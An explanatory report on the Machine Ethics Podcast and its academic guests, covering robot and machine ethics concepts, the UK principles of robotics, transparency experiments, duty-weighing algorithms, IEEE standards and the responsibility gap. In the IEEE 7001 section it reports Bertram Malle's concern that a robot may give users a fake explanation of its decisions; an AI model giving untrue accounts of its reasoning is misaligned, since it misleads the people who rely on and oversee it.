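# The Machine Ethics Podcast: interviews with academics in robot ethics and machine ethics

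## The podcast, its host and the questions it asks

The Machine Ethics Podcast is a series of audio interviews about artificial intelligence (AI), automation and their effects on society. Ben Byford, a British AI ethics consultant who also teaches coding, design and data science and designs computer games, has hosted it since March 2016. He has talked to philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers, novelists and company founders. A minority of his guests are academics who study how to build machines that make moral decisions, or how people ought to design and treat robots. Their interviews, which begin in 2017, informally record what these researchers were arguing about and how the arguments shifted once chatbots came into general use.

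Byford, who works in Bristol, came to the subject from the web industry. He worked mainly as a freelance web designer between 2009 and 2018, often as a go-between for developers and their clients, according to SOUR's *"Machine Learning Ethics" ft. Ben Byford* (2025), the notes to an interview with him. In *Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast*, a three-minute introduction for new listeners, Byford (2021) says the series grew out of his interest in AI, big data and automation in 2015 and his wish to learn from the people he interviewed. His biography on the site says the podcast started in 2015, but the Machine Ethics Podcast catalogue dates the first episode to 8 March 2016. In that episode, Nick Reed of TRL, a British transport research company, explained how the UK was testing automated cars. Two of the next five episodes were also about cars, one on the law and one on insurance.

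Byford chose the name Machine Ethics before he found out that academics already used the phrase for a subject of their own. "I thought machine ethics was a cool name," he recalled in *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), an interview with one of the field's early authors. He then spent more and more time on the academic subject. This helps to explain why so much of the podcast is about topics other than machine ethics.

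Episode 119 appeared on 1 December 2026, by the dates on the Machine Ethics Podcast home page, which works out at a little under one episode a month. The catalogue does not sort guests by profession, so a count of the academics needs a rule. One workable rule is to take guests who held a university post or a doctoral place and whose research concerned the ethics of AI, robots or data, going by the biographies in the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlist* for philosophy and its *Playlist* for robots. That gives 22 episodes and 23 guests. Fourteen of the 23 worked at UK or European universities:

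- Eleven were in the UK: Joanna Bryson and Rob Wortham at Bath, Alan Winfield at the University of the West of England, Luciano Floridi and Carissa Véliz at Oxford, Miranda Mowbray at Bristol, Kate Devlin at King's College London, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney at Cambridge, Oliver Bridge at Exeter, and Rebecca Raper at Oxford Brookes and later Cranfield.
- Three were elsewhere in Europe: Marija Slavkovik at Bergen, John Danaher at Galway and Mark Coeckelbergh at Vienna.

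The other nine worked in the United States. The count is a minimum because it leaves out Enrico Panai, who teaches at several European institutions but whose main work is consulting and technical standards, and researchers on neither list, such as Andrew McStay, who studies software said to detect emotions. Even under a broader rule, academics in these fields would account for perhaps a quarter of the episodes.

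Byford himself uses the label "machine ethics" even more narrowly. In June 2026 the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Playlist* for machine ethics had nine items, including a review of 2024 with a Bristol consultant. It did not include Slavkovik, although her biography on the same site contains a definition of machine ethics. Earlier, when this playlist had seven items, the podcast's *Playlists* page had eighteen under "Business".

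### Format and funding

Most episodes are a single conversation lasting from forty minutes to about an hour, with a short introduction and some closing thoughts from Byford. He begins by asking what AI is, or what it means to the guest, and near the end asks what excites and scares them about it. These fixed questions allow some comparison between guests who otherwise discussed quite different things. Byford has edited the answers into compilations: three of "What is AI?" (2019, 2021 and 2024), two of what scares people (2021 and 2024) and two of what excites them (2021 and 2025).

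The opening question rarely produces a settled definition of artificial intelligence. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), Jen Semler, a philosopher and postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech in New York, split it into three questions: how people use the term, what artificial intelligence would really be, and how people should use the term. She thought it was too late to change the usage.

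Episodes also appear on AIhub, a website run by the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence. For example, AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2026) carried the Semler interview on 24 February, twenty days after Byford released it. Byford recorded the conversation on 24 November 2025, more than two months before releasing it, so the guest's opinions are older than either publication date suggests.

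Listeners support the podcast through Patreon, a service for regular donations, and some episodes have a sponsor. In July 2018 Byford announced a consultancy, Ethical by Design, for companies that want to build AI responsibly, and the Machine Ethics Podcast site directs potential clients to it. He therefore earns money from something that many of his guests recommend, which is relevant when they discuss whether companies should employ ethicists. In the Semler interview he complained that the industry's interest in responsible AI had "completely gone out the window" with generative AI. He may well be right, but he has a financial interest in that market.

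Airia, which sells companies a platform for building AI tools, sponsored the same episode, and Byford read its advertisement before the conversation. The sponsorship did not make the episode noticeably less critical. Semler said that it would be naive to expect technology companies to act for everyone's benefit, and that for now people should keep moral decisions for themselves.

### Machine ethics, robot ethics and AI ethics

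The guests use several overlapping names for what they study. One case helps to separate them. A robot in a care home brings a resident her tablet, and she says she does not want it. The tablet would make her more comfortable for the afternoon, and missing it would do her no lasting damage. The robot can remind her again later, leave her in peace, or tell a nurse.

The case resembles one that two of Byford's guests, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, worked on with a real machine. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010), they gave Nao, a toddler-sized robot, a principle for deciding how often to remind people about their medicine and when to notify an overseer such as a doctor. The choice involves three duties: to let the person benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing it might cause, and to respect the person's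 autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Autonomy probably outweighs the other two duties when the medicine is a painkiller, but it may not when the medicine is a heart drug.

*Machine ethics* is the study of how to build machines that can make moral decisions themselves. In the care home, its question is how the robot should work out what to do when the resident refuses. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), an early statement of the field's aims, insists that the field needs both professions, because making ethical decisions every day does not make someone an expert in ethics.

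*Robot ethics* is the study of how people should design, use and treat robots. Its questions are about human decisions, such as whether the home may give this job to a robot at all, and whether the designers may give the robot a pleading voice to make residents feel guilty about refusing. Another is who is accountable if the robot keeps quiet and the resident falls ill. Some robot ethicists also ask whether there would be anything wrong with hitting the robot.

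*AI ethics* is the study of how people and organisations should build and use AI, and it usually treats the AI as a tool. It includes software with no body, and has grown to be by far the largest of the three fields. In the care home, it would cover who can see the log of refusals (perhaps the resident's family or an insurer), whether the manufacturer tested the system on people like the resident, and whether the nurses can find out why the system called them.

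The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* counts a question as an ethical problem only when "we do not readily know what the right thing to do is", and this is the sense that interests these researchers. The refused tablet qualifies because a thoughtful nurse could hesitate over it, whereas using the robot to steal the resident's jewellery would be clearly wrong.

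Researchers do not all follow these definitions. Bridge, who lectures in education at Exeter and studies moral development, made nearly the same distinction between AI ethics and machine ethics in Byford and Bridge (2025), *Fostering morality with Dr Oliver Bridge*. But when Winfield, Michael and colleagues introduced the subject to engineers in *Machine Ethics*, their subtitle referred to both the design and the governance of ethical AI. Governance is something people do to machines, so under the definitions above it belongs to the other two fields. When a guest uses one of the three terms, the discussion that follows is a safer guide to the meaning than the term itself.

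A *moral agent* can act for moral reasons and can be responsible for what it does. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests deserve moral consideration, whether or not it can act morally. "Patient" has no medical meaning here, so the example calls the woman a resident. She is both an agent and a patient, because she would be to blame if she threw the tablet at her neighbour, and her comfort and wishes count. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and most people would say the same of a dog. Semler's examples of what people can count as moral patients include insects and the environment.

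The robot is harder to classify because *artificial moral agent*, the term for what machine ethics sets out to build, has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the robot qualifies if it behaves as morality requires, leaving the room or calling the nurse when it should. Slavkovik's definition of machine ethics, which refers to programming "various levels of ethical behaviour in artificial agents", requires only this. On the strong reading, the robot must also leave *because* the resident's choice matters, which is how Semler described the field's goal to Byford. A well-made timer might meet the weak standard in this one room. Nobody knows how to build a machine that would meet the strong one, and Semler told Byford that the only reliable way she knew to produce a moral agent was to have a child and raise it. Much of the apparent disagreement between the guests arises because some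 have the weak reading in mind and others the strong one.

Researchers also disagree about method. In a *top-down* approach, engineers give the machine explicit moral principles. They might write that the robot must accept a competent adult's refusal after one further reminder, unless the missed dose could cause serious harm, in which case it must call a nurse. A nurse can read that rule and object to it. But "competent" and "serious" are hard to turn into something a robot can measure, and the rule may not cover situations its author never thought of.

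In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns moral behaviour from cases or experience. The engineers might collect several thousand refusals, record what good nurses did each time, and train the robot to do the same. The robot could handle situations no one wrote a rule for, but it would also pick up the nurses' bad habits, and it may be impossible to tell what it has learned. Byford raised this last worry with Semler, saying it is hard to know from outside whether a system weighed the considerations or merely followed how similar cases in its data had ended.

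Many proposals mix the two approaches. For the Andersons' robot, the designers decided which duties mattered, and a computer program then learned from cases how to balance them. Wallach, whose book *Moral Machines* (with Colin Allen) helped define the field, told Byford in 2024 that researchers were still only formulating a few experiments with such hybrids, and that very little work had been done overall.

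### What an interview can prove

An interview is good evidence of what a researcher thought, or was willing to say, on a particular day, but much weaker evidence that the researcher was right. Byford is curious rather than hostile. He sometimes objects, as when he suggested to Bridge that the ancient Greek idea of virtue was made for ancient Greeks, but more often he agrees and moves on. After the Semler interview, he told listeners that he had been asking "wonky questions" and had missed chances to follow up. Guests also try out unfinished work. Semler said that one of her main arguments came from a paper she was still writing, and that she would "workshop" it on him. Where a guest has published the same argument, the paper is a better place to judge it, because the guest has had to answer objections to publish it.

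Quotations from the podcast can mislead because speakers misspeak and transcripts contain errors. At one point Semler said that consciousness is necessary for moral agency, the opposite of the view she defends, and immediately corrected herself, saying she had meant moral patiency. A quotation that left out the correction would reverse her position. The transcript also misprints "moral patiency" as "moral patience". In the Wallach transcript, which a speech-recognition service produced, the chess champion Garry Kasparov appears as "Gary Casper off". A wrong date or a garbled name for a little-known scientist would be harder to spot.

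The catalogue lists transcripts for only eleven of the 22 episodes with academics, and for none of the eight released before September 2019. Those eight include the interviews with Bryson, Winfield and the Andersons, who did much to shape the subject. For episodes without a transcript, the only written record is a short list of topics. Byford's *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson* has no transcript, according to its page, and the catalogue's summary of the episode includes the phrase "AI as the continuation of humanity into space". A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone which of the three speakers raised the idea or whether any of them believed it, though the recording would settle that. The guests' papers can supply their arguments, but not what they said to Byford.

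The published listening figures don't show which interviews mattered. Each episode page counts plays and downloads through the podcast's own website, which leaves out people who listen on an app, as most podcast listeners do. The count is 277 for Semler, 318 for Wallach, and 427 for the three-minute introduction of 2021, which has been online years longer. On Castbox, one of the smaller apps, Byford's *Machine Ethics Podcast episodes* had 335 subscribers and 1,942 plays when it had 109 episodes, or about eighteen plays per episode.

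## 2017 and 2018: robots as products, transparency and the first moral algorithms

The interviews with academics in these fields began on 3 March 2017 with Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath. *AI as slaves with Joanna J Bryson* (Byford, 2017) lists the new principles of robotics and "AI as slaves" among its topics. This episode and the others below have no transcripts, so this report takes the guests' arguments mainly from their papers.

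### Bryson's argument from ownership

The comparison with slaves came from *Robots Should Be Slaves*, a book chapter on artificial companions in which Bryson (2010) explained that she meant "servants you own", not people you own. She defined a robot broadly as anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, including a digital assistant that only listens and talks.

The argument starts from the premise that robots exist only because people decide to build them. People also determine a robot's goals, either by setting them directly or by choosing how the robot learns them.

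Bryson concluded from this that responsibility for robots should work as it does for other tools. When a tool does damage, the fault ordinarily lies with the operator, or with the manufacturer if the tool was defective. A mobile gun is more dangerous than a cash machine or a dishwasher, but it is no more a moral agent. If an army could blame its robots, commanders would escape responsibility, much as they did when a few privates were blamed for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Her civilian example was an unstaffed railway station. It may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could, but if the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or find the passenger a taxi to the airport. The company saves a salary, but it also lowers the standard of service that anyone can demand of it.

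Another of Bryson's reasons for denying robots personhood was that people have limited time and attention for relationships, and may take what they give a machine from each other. She allowed for exceptions, since isolated old people are healthier with a dog and some might benefit from a robot. As a general policy, though, she wanted people to give robots little more time and attention than their usefulness justified.

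The argument concludes that builders should not make robots that are persons, because people will own whatever they manufacture and owning persons is wrong. In practice, builders should continuously back up a robot's memory off-site, mass-produce its body and avoid making it look human where possible, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human over a robot from a burning building.

This argument allows for machines that can suffer. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, accepted that suffering might be feasible in a robot and compared building it in to fitting a car with faulty brakes. But the argument does require builders to be able to tell whether a design would produce a moral patient. In 2010 Bryson wrote that a robot could mind frustration only if someone programmed it to. That is plausible when an engineer has written out the robot's goals, but less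 so when a system has learned from data and its makers are unsure what it has learned. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had recommended erring on the side of caution about which things count as agents. Bryson answered that this caution also does harm, by misplacing resources and blame.

Bryson's vocabulary can confuse readers because the chapter uses "moral agency" to mean being something people have obligations to, which other guests would call moral patiency. She wanted robots to have neither moral agency nor moral patiency.

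She has since given up the title's comparison but not the argument. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) said she had taken for granted that no human may be a slave, so she had thought the word would make clear that robots are not human. She later realized that nobody can use the word without invoking its history, and she stopped using the line in talks more than a year before Byford put it in an episode title. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of a podcast about science fiction, Molinsky reported her regret that readers thought she meant robots could be human and people should treat them badly anyway. She had chosen her title after an earlier paper with a duller one attracted little notice.

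In the same episode, Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, raised an objection that a new title would not answer. He said that treating a thing like a slave could affect its owner the way slavery affected slave owners, even if the thing is not conscious. Bryson's 2010 chapter partly answers this by suggesting that people who dislike the idea of a servant think of the robot as an extension of their own mind. That may be difficult with a machine that looks or talks like a person. When Bryson worked at MIT in the 1990s on a humanoid robot that did not function and was not plugged in, colleagues told her it would be unethical to unplug it.

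### The UK principles of robotics

Bryson had already helped to turn much of this into policy. In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (the EPSRC) and one for the arts and humanities, brought together a group of specialists to discuss robots in society. According to Bryson, the funders feared that the public would reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food. The group's rules went online in 2011, but a journal did not publish them until April 2017, a month after her interview. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, give each rule in a semi-legal and a plain version. In substance they are:

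1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are artefacts. Designers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
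5. People should be able to find out who has legal responsibility for any robot.

The first three correct the laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his stories, which order robots not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect themselves. Boden and colleagues objected that these laws address robots, when any law should address the people who design and use them. They also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers and owners give robots the means of self-defence. The exception for national security was a compromise. Bryson recalled that most of those present would have preferred no exception, but armies were already using robots as weapons, and a list that opened with a false statement would have had less influence.

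The fourth principle was the hardest to word. The group had in mind a lonely person who becomes attached to a robot toy, and a manufacturer who then claims that the toy has needs that cost money. The principle still allowed a robot to give an impression of intelligence, provided its user could "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it was. Some roboticists replied that a machine cannot relieve loneliness without deceiving people. Bryson thought this should be tested by experiment, but she doubted the claim because people become attached to characters they know are fictional. Her comparison is persuasive for most readers of novels, but less so for a user with dementia who cannot keep in mind what the machine is.

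The group drew on the UK's register of car keepers for the fifth principle. If a stray robot damages a house, the householder should be able to trace the person responsible for it, just as a car's keeper can be traced from its number plate.

Although the principles are not law, Bryson called them policy because a substantial part of the affected community had agreed on them and a government website had published them. She knew of no author who was entirely happy with the result. BS 8611, a British Standard on the ethical design of robots, later incorporated the principles. In 2023 she instead recommended to a doctoral student the 2019 principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. She thought these were largely the same five principles, with improvements such as a mention of sustainability.

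### Wortham's experiment

Rob Wortham, then a doctoral student at Bath, studied what it would take to put the fourth principle into practice. *Robot transparency with Rob Wortham* (Byford, 2017), released that April, lists people's mental models of robots among its topics. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) explain why these models matter in *What Does the Robot Think?* People interpret a machine's behaviour using abilities that evolved for understanding humans and other animals, but the machine may not work in the same way. In a care home or hospital, misunderstanding a robot could leave someone deceived or hurt. Transparency is also relevant to Bryson's worry about blame, since earlier research had associated it with people giving less credit and blame to the robot and more to the humans.

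Their robot, R5, was a cheap tracked vehicle that searched a pen for people. Its software had six "drives", or possible goals, in order of priority: sleep to save the battery, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid an imminent collision, and roam. Sensor readings triggered a drive, and a more urgent drive could interrupt it. A program called ABOD3 displayed the drives as a diagram and highlighted any that were active.

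In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 and a researcher, 23 with the diagram and 22 without it. The experimenters had matched the groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher scored each answer out of two without knowing which group it came from. The team discarded a fourth question, about why the robot stopped, as ambiguous.

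| Result of the online experiment | Video only | Video with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.0065). In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) then tested 55 adults who watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol. The monitor was off for 28 of them and on for 27. The diagram again improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.0013).

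An average of 3.39 out of 6 still leaves a lot of misunderstanding. One person who saw the diagram and had a degree in science or engineering thought the robot was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Some of the gain may also have come from reading the names of the drives, one of which was "Detect Human". Those names would still help a visitor who meets the robot in a corridor, but reading them is a more modest achievement than understanding how the robot decides.

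Most worryingly, people without the diagram were nearly as likely to say that they understood the robot's objective, although their descriptions of it were much less accurate. A manufacturer that asked customers whether its robot seemed clear could therefore be wrongly reassured. Later research found such impressions hard to control. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), which developed a questionnaire for perceived transparency, reports that making a robot more predictable also changes other impressions of it.

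The team had expected the diagram to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. Instead, more of the online viewers said it was thinking, perhaps because they had assumed that moving around a room was easy and were surprised by how many behaviours it took. So a display can correct people's beliefs about what a robot does without making them see it more as an appliance, as Bryson wanted. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot speak its choices aloud and found a comparable improvement in understanding.

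### Winfield's ethical black box

Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, was another author of the UK principles. *Robotics and autonomy with Alan Winfield* (Byford, 2017) lists transparency and the role of standards among the topics of his July conversation with Byford. In the same year, Winfield and Marina Jirotka, an Oxford computer scientist, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. After an accident, investigators could use the record to work out what happened and why, and so who was responsible.

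If a care home resident falls beside a robot with nobody else in the room, she may not remember the fall, and the manufacturer has an interest in blaming something other than the robot. A recorder could show whether the robot had detected her, which behaviour was active and what command went to its wheels. Wortham's diagram helps people who are watching the robot at the time, so it would be no use after the fall.

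R5 already had the beginnings of such a recorder. It sent a time-stamped report of each step in its plan to a laptop for storage. This was easy because R5 followed a plan that a person had written. If a robot runs on a large neural network, the same kind of log might show what the sensors detected and what the motors did without making clear why. A Good Men Project biography of the researcher Anouk van Maris, who took her doctorate at the Bristol laboratory Winfield co-founded, describes work on a black box for generating explanations of a robot's decisions. Such recorders also conflict with the second UK principle. A device that records continuously in someone's bedroom needs rules on who may open it and how long it keeps the data.

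Winfield was still discussing transparency nine years later. In March 2026, he talked about developing new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026). By then he had helped to draft several such standards, including the transparency standard of the IEEE, an international engineering body.

### The Andersons: learning to weigh duties

In her chapter, Bryson rejects the idea that machines make ethical decisions and prefers to say that people operate them correctly within set limits. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whom Byford interviewed in October 2017, had been working on machines that do make ethical decisions since at least 2005. Byford's list of topics includes "Everything is going to have to have some ethic", an idea the Andersons put into practice with their medication-reminder robot.

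In a published discussion of their project, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues say they aim to create ethical agents that rely neither on imperfect human behaviour nor on a preloaded hierarchy of laws. The designers score how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale such as −2 to +2. Ethicists, rather than ordinary people, say which action is right in some clear cases. A learning program then searches for a rule that reproduces their verdicts.

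In this invented example with two cases, each number is the score for notifying the doctor minus the score for leaving the patient alone.

| Refused medicine | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0 | +2 | −2 | Leave the patient alone |
| Heart drug | +2 | +2 | −2 | Notify the doctor |

The program begins with the most general rule, which is to always notify the doctor. The painkiller case contradicts this rule, so the program narrows it as little as possible, to notifying only if doing so is at least one point better at preventing harm. If a third medicine scores +1 for preventing harm and the same as the others on the remaining duties, the robot will notify the doctor, even though no ethicist has considered that medicine.

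The scores also change with time. In the Andersons' design, a doctor tells the robot when a dose is due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, and gives similar figures for the benefit. As the hours pass, the case for intervening grows stronger, so the robot might leave a patient alone at noon and call the doctor at four. Anyone can read the rule and trace it to the cases behind it, which is an advantage over a system simply trained on thousands of nurses' decisions.

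One objection is that a machine doesn't need several duties. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* defends the view that a properly programmed machine may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means securing enough of it but not necessarily the most. Such a machine would have no duties to balance against each other. The Andersons could reply with the painkiller example. Most people think a competent adult may refuse the painkiller even if taking it would make her feel better, but a robot that counted only welfare could justify her right to refuse only by how she felt. It might still leave her alone if she was comfortable enough, but her comfort is the wrong reason to do so.

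Disagreement among ethicists is a more serious problem, because the rule can only be as good as the verdicts it was learned from. Someone who thought autonomy mattered less would have referred the painkiller case to the doctor, and the program would have learned a different rule. The Andersons would let machines act only where ethicists agree. That is sensible for pill reminders, but it doesn't settle what an automated car should do when a collision is unavoidable and ethicists disagree.

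### Leben: the worst-off person's chances

Derek Leben, a philosopher then at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown, proposed a procedure that could cover such collisions. *How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben* (Byford, 2018) lists topics including John Rawls's original position, a "maximin" approach to machine ethics, and whether a robot should respect a person's consent when that person's life is in danger. Leben had just published *Ethics for Robots*, which applies the method to vehicles, medical technology and weapons. He has since moved to Carnegie Mellon University and written a book on fairness in AI, according to *Derek Leben* from The Road to Accountable AI.

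The original position is a thought experiment about fairness. Rawls, an American political philosopher, imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they would be in it, including whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Since nobody could favour themselves, whatever they agreed to would be fair. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. The maximin rule formalises this idea by selecting the option whose worst outcome is best.

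In an invented example, a car cannot avoid a collision and has two options. Option A gives one person a 0.95 chance of survival and another 0.25. Option B gives them 0.60 and 0.50. The lowest chance is 0.25 under A and 0.50 under B, so a car programmed to follow maximin would choose B. Adding the chances gives 1.20 expected survivors under A and 1.10 under B, so a car programmed to maximize expected survivors would choose A.

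In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi used Rawls's own thought experiment to make the best-known objection to maximin. Someone who does not know which of the two people they will be, and thinks each equally likely, has an average chance of 0.60 under A and 0.55 under B, so a self-interested person would choose A. Rawls replied that people in the original position have no basis for assigning those probabilities, and that some outcomes are so bad that no one would risk them.

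The reply has some force with two people, since a one-in-four chance of survival is terrible and B doubles it. But maximin requires helping the worst-off person however small the gain to them and however large the loss to everyone else. Suppose one option gives nine people a 0.99 chance of survival and a tenth person 0.24, while the other gives all ten 0.25. Maximin requires the second, which raises the tenth person's chance by one percentage point and can be expected to result in about seven more deaths. Refusing to gamble cannot explain that choice, because the worst position is almost equally bad either way. Rawls used maximin to choose the basic institutions of a society and did not recommend it as a general rule for decisions under uncertainty, so applying it to a single collision needs a defence that his argument does not provide.

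## 2019 to 2023: standards, responsibility and robot rights

By 2019, the IEEE was trying to develop standards that engineers could follow, based on principles like those Bryson and Winfield had helped to write. The director of its ethics initiative, John C. Havens, came on the podcast that November. Havens, who is not an academic, had been a professional actor for more than fifteen years and then a public relations executive. In *Metrics for wellbeing with John C. Havens* (Byford and Havens, 2019), he recalled looking for a code of ethics for AI in 2012 and 2013, while writing articles on the subject. Nearly everyone he asked referred him to Asimov's laws. The UK principles were already online, but apparently few people in his circle had heard of them.

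### Ethically Aligned Design

The initiative produced a book of recommendations, *Ethically Aligned Design*. The IEEE released the first edition in 2019, after two drafts for public comment. The book's eight general principles are human rights, well-being, data agency, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse and competence. It is free to read. The book is not itself a standard, but the initiative also proposed standards, and fifteen working groups were drafting them by the time of the interview.

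Havens spoke mostly about data agency, meaning a person's control over how others use data about them. Currently, a website presents its terms and the visitor accepts them. Havens wanted visitors to present their own terms too, in a form software can read. He imagined about ten drop-down menus that would let someone be relaxed about shopping data and strict about medical data. An airport might still insist on surveillance, but the passenger's protest would be on record, and Havens thought many such protests together would make a difference.

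Havens also described an algorithmic agent that would represent a person as a lawyer does. Suppose an insurer's software asks a care home for a record of the medicines a resident has refused. Her agent would respond on her terms and tell her about the request. Havens thought this would complement privacy law, which relies on governments and companies to protect people's data but gives people no way to speak for themselves.

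Havens answered the objection that companies would ignore the terms by saying that nobody gives up on human rights because some countries violate them. That is a good reason for people to state their terms, but it doesn't give companies a reason to obey them. He also argued that obeying them could make commercial sense. Every advertiser can already buy tracking data, so it gives none of them an advantage, whereas a razor company that respected a customer's terms could hear from him directly and spend less on finding him. This might persuade the razor company, but it would not persuade the companies that profit from the tracking, as Havens acknowledged when he made an exception for telecoms firms and Facebook. The law would probably have to require those companies to comply.

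Havens also wanted a measure of success other than gross domestic product (GDP), which goes up when a traffic jam burns more fuel or an oil spill creates clean-up jobs, and leaves out unpaid care. He preferred New Zealand's approach of budgeting for well-being, with indicators for areas such as caregiving, education and the environment alongside the financial ones. The makers of an automated car would then have to report its effect on emissions and green space as well as its sales.

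Byford objected that land freed from car parks might become housing or shops instead of parks. Havens replied that planners might sometimes keep the green space and sometimes choose solar-powered flats. So people can use indicators to see what a city gives up, but they still have to decide whether the flats are worth it. Some of Havens's evidence was also shaky. He half-remembered a report that suicides had risen by 40% in a year, but US government statisticians had just reported a 56% rise over ten years among people aged 10 to 24.

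### The standards, and how to score a care robot

Several of the working groups finished their standards. The years below are from the standards' official names, though some came out a few months later.

| IEEE standard | Subject | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 7010 | Assessing effects on human well-being | 2020 |
| 7000 | Addressing ethical concerns during design | 2021 |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | 2021 |
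| 7002 | Data privacy | 2022 |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | 2024 |
| 7012 | Machine-readable personal privacy terms | 2025 |

The last of these standards covers the personal terms that Havens described. None of the six came from P7006, the project on algorithmic agents. An IEEE standard normally stays active for ten years before it needs revision, so all six are still within that period in 2026.

Winfield chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, and Wortham co-wrote the paper that introduced the draft. The standard sets out transparency as something an assessor can test. Because people need different things from transparency, a system gets a separate score for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Scores run from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The levels for users are roughly as follows,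 with invented examples from a care home.

| Level | What users get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of how the system works and behaves in typical situations | A manual explains what happens when a resident refuses a pill |
| 2 | Interactive training | A nurse practises with a simulated refusal |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what it just did | "I called the nurse because the dose was four hours late" |
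| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | A daughter asks what the robot would do if her mother fell |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | The robot gives a nurse more detail than a resident |

A robot with a manual, a training program and a button for explaining its last action would score 3 for users. If it kept no record of its actions, it would score 0 for accident investigators, and its score for users would not offset this. The standard sets no passing scores, but a manufacturer, buyer or regulator can set targets before anyone builds the robot, and an assessor can check the finished product against them.

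The user levels describe what a robot provides, not what people understand. People can also misjudge their own understanding, as Wortham's viewers did, so a care home would need to test whether residents and nurses understand the robot, as well as testing the robot itself.

The robot's explanation may also be untrue. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, raised this risk in *Social robots with Bertram Malle* (Byford and Malle, 2019). He said that if a neural network makes the decision, the user will either not understand the real explanation or receive a fake one. He wanted robots to reason with goals, beliefs and norms at some level, so that they could report their actual reasons. A fluent answer from the level 3 button could do harm if it persuaded a nurse to trust a decision that the robot had made for a different reason.

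Compliance with IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. The IEEE has made the text free to read, which removes one obstacle to adoption but does not show that manufacturers use it. Evidence of uptake is clearer for the related standard IEEE 7000, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted in 2022. Standards were also a minor topic on the podcast, whose playlist on them contains only the interviews with Havens and Winfield.

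### The responsibility gap

A good record can show what a machine did without settling who is to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for machines that learn, the answer may be nobody. Suppose an automated car that learned to drive from data hits a pedestrian who is carrying a large mirror across the road. Applied to this case, his argument runs:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have known enough about what would cause it, and had enough control to prevent it.
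2. The engineers could not have predicted how the car would react to the mirror, because its behaviour came from training and not from rules they wrote.
3. The passenger could not have predicted it either, and was not driving.
4. The car cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the death.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

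The best reply is that the second premise requires too much foresight. A dog's owner cannot predict which child it will bite, but is still responsible for letting a dangerous dog loose in a playground. Likewise, the manufacturer can be to blame without having thought of mirrors. It knew that the car would meet objects missing from its training data and might hit some of them. If it tested too little or released the car too early, it was negligent and is to blame. If it took all reasonable care, the death was an accident, as when a careful driver has a first seizure at the wheel. The driver's victim has no one to blame either, but few people would call that a gap in our idea of responsibility. The manufacturer may still owe the family compensation, since the law can require payment without fault.

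This reply works well for the mirror, but less well for a car that hits someone any attentive driver would have seen. A human driver who did that would usually be to blame. If the manufacturer took reasonable care, replacing the driver has turned a wrong into an accident, and the victim's family may reasonably feel they have lost something. But this is a drawback of automation to weigh against the lives it saves, not a case where someone ought to be blamed and nobody can be. The more common problem is probably that someone was negligent and nobody can prove who, and Winfield's recorder would help with that.

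*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract on moral judgment in human-robot interaction, calls the question hotly contested. In its example, an AI triage tool wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. It adds that, according to recent responses, such cases may be easier than they first appear.

### Gambelin: do safer cars deserve more blame?

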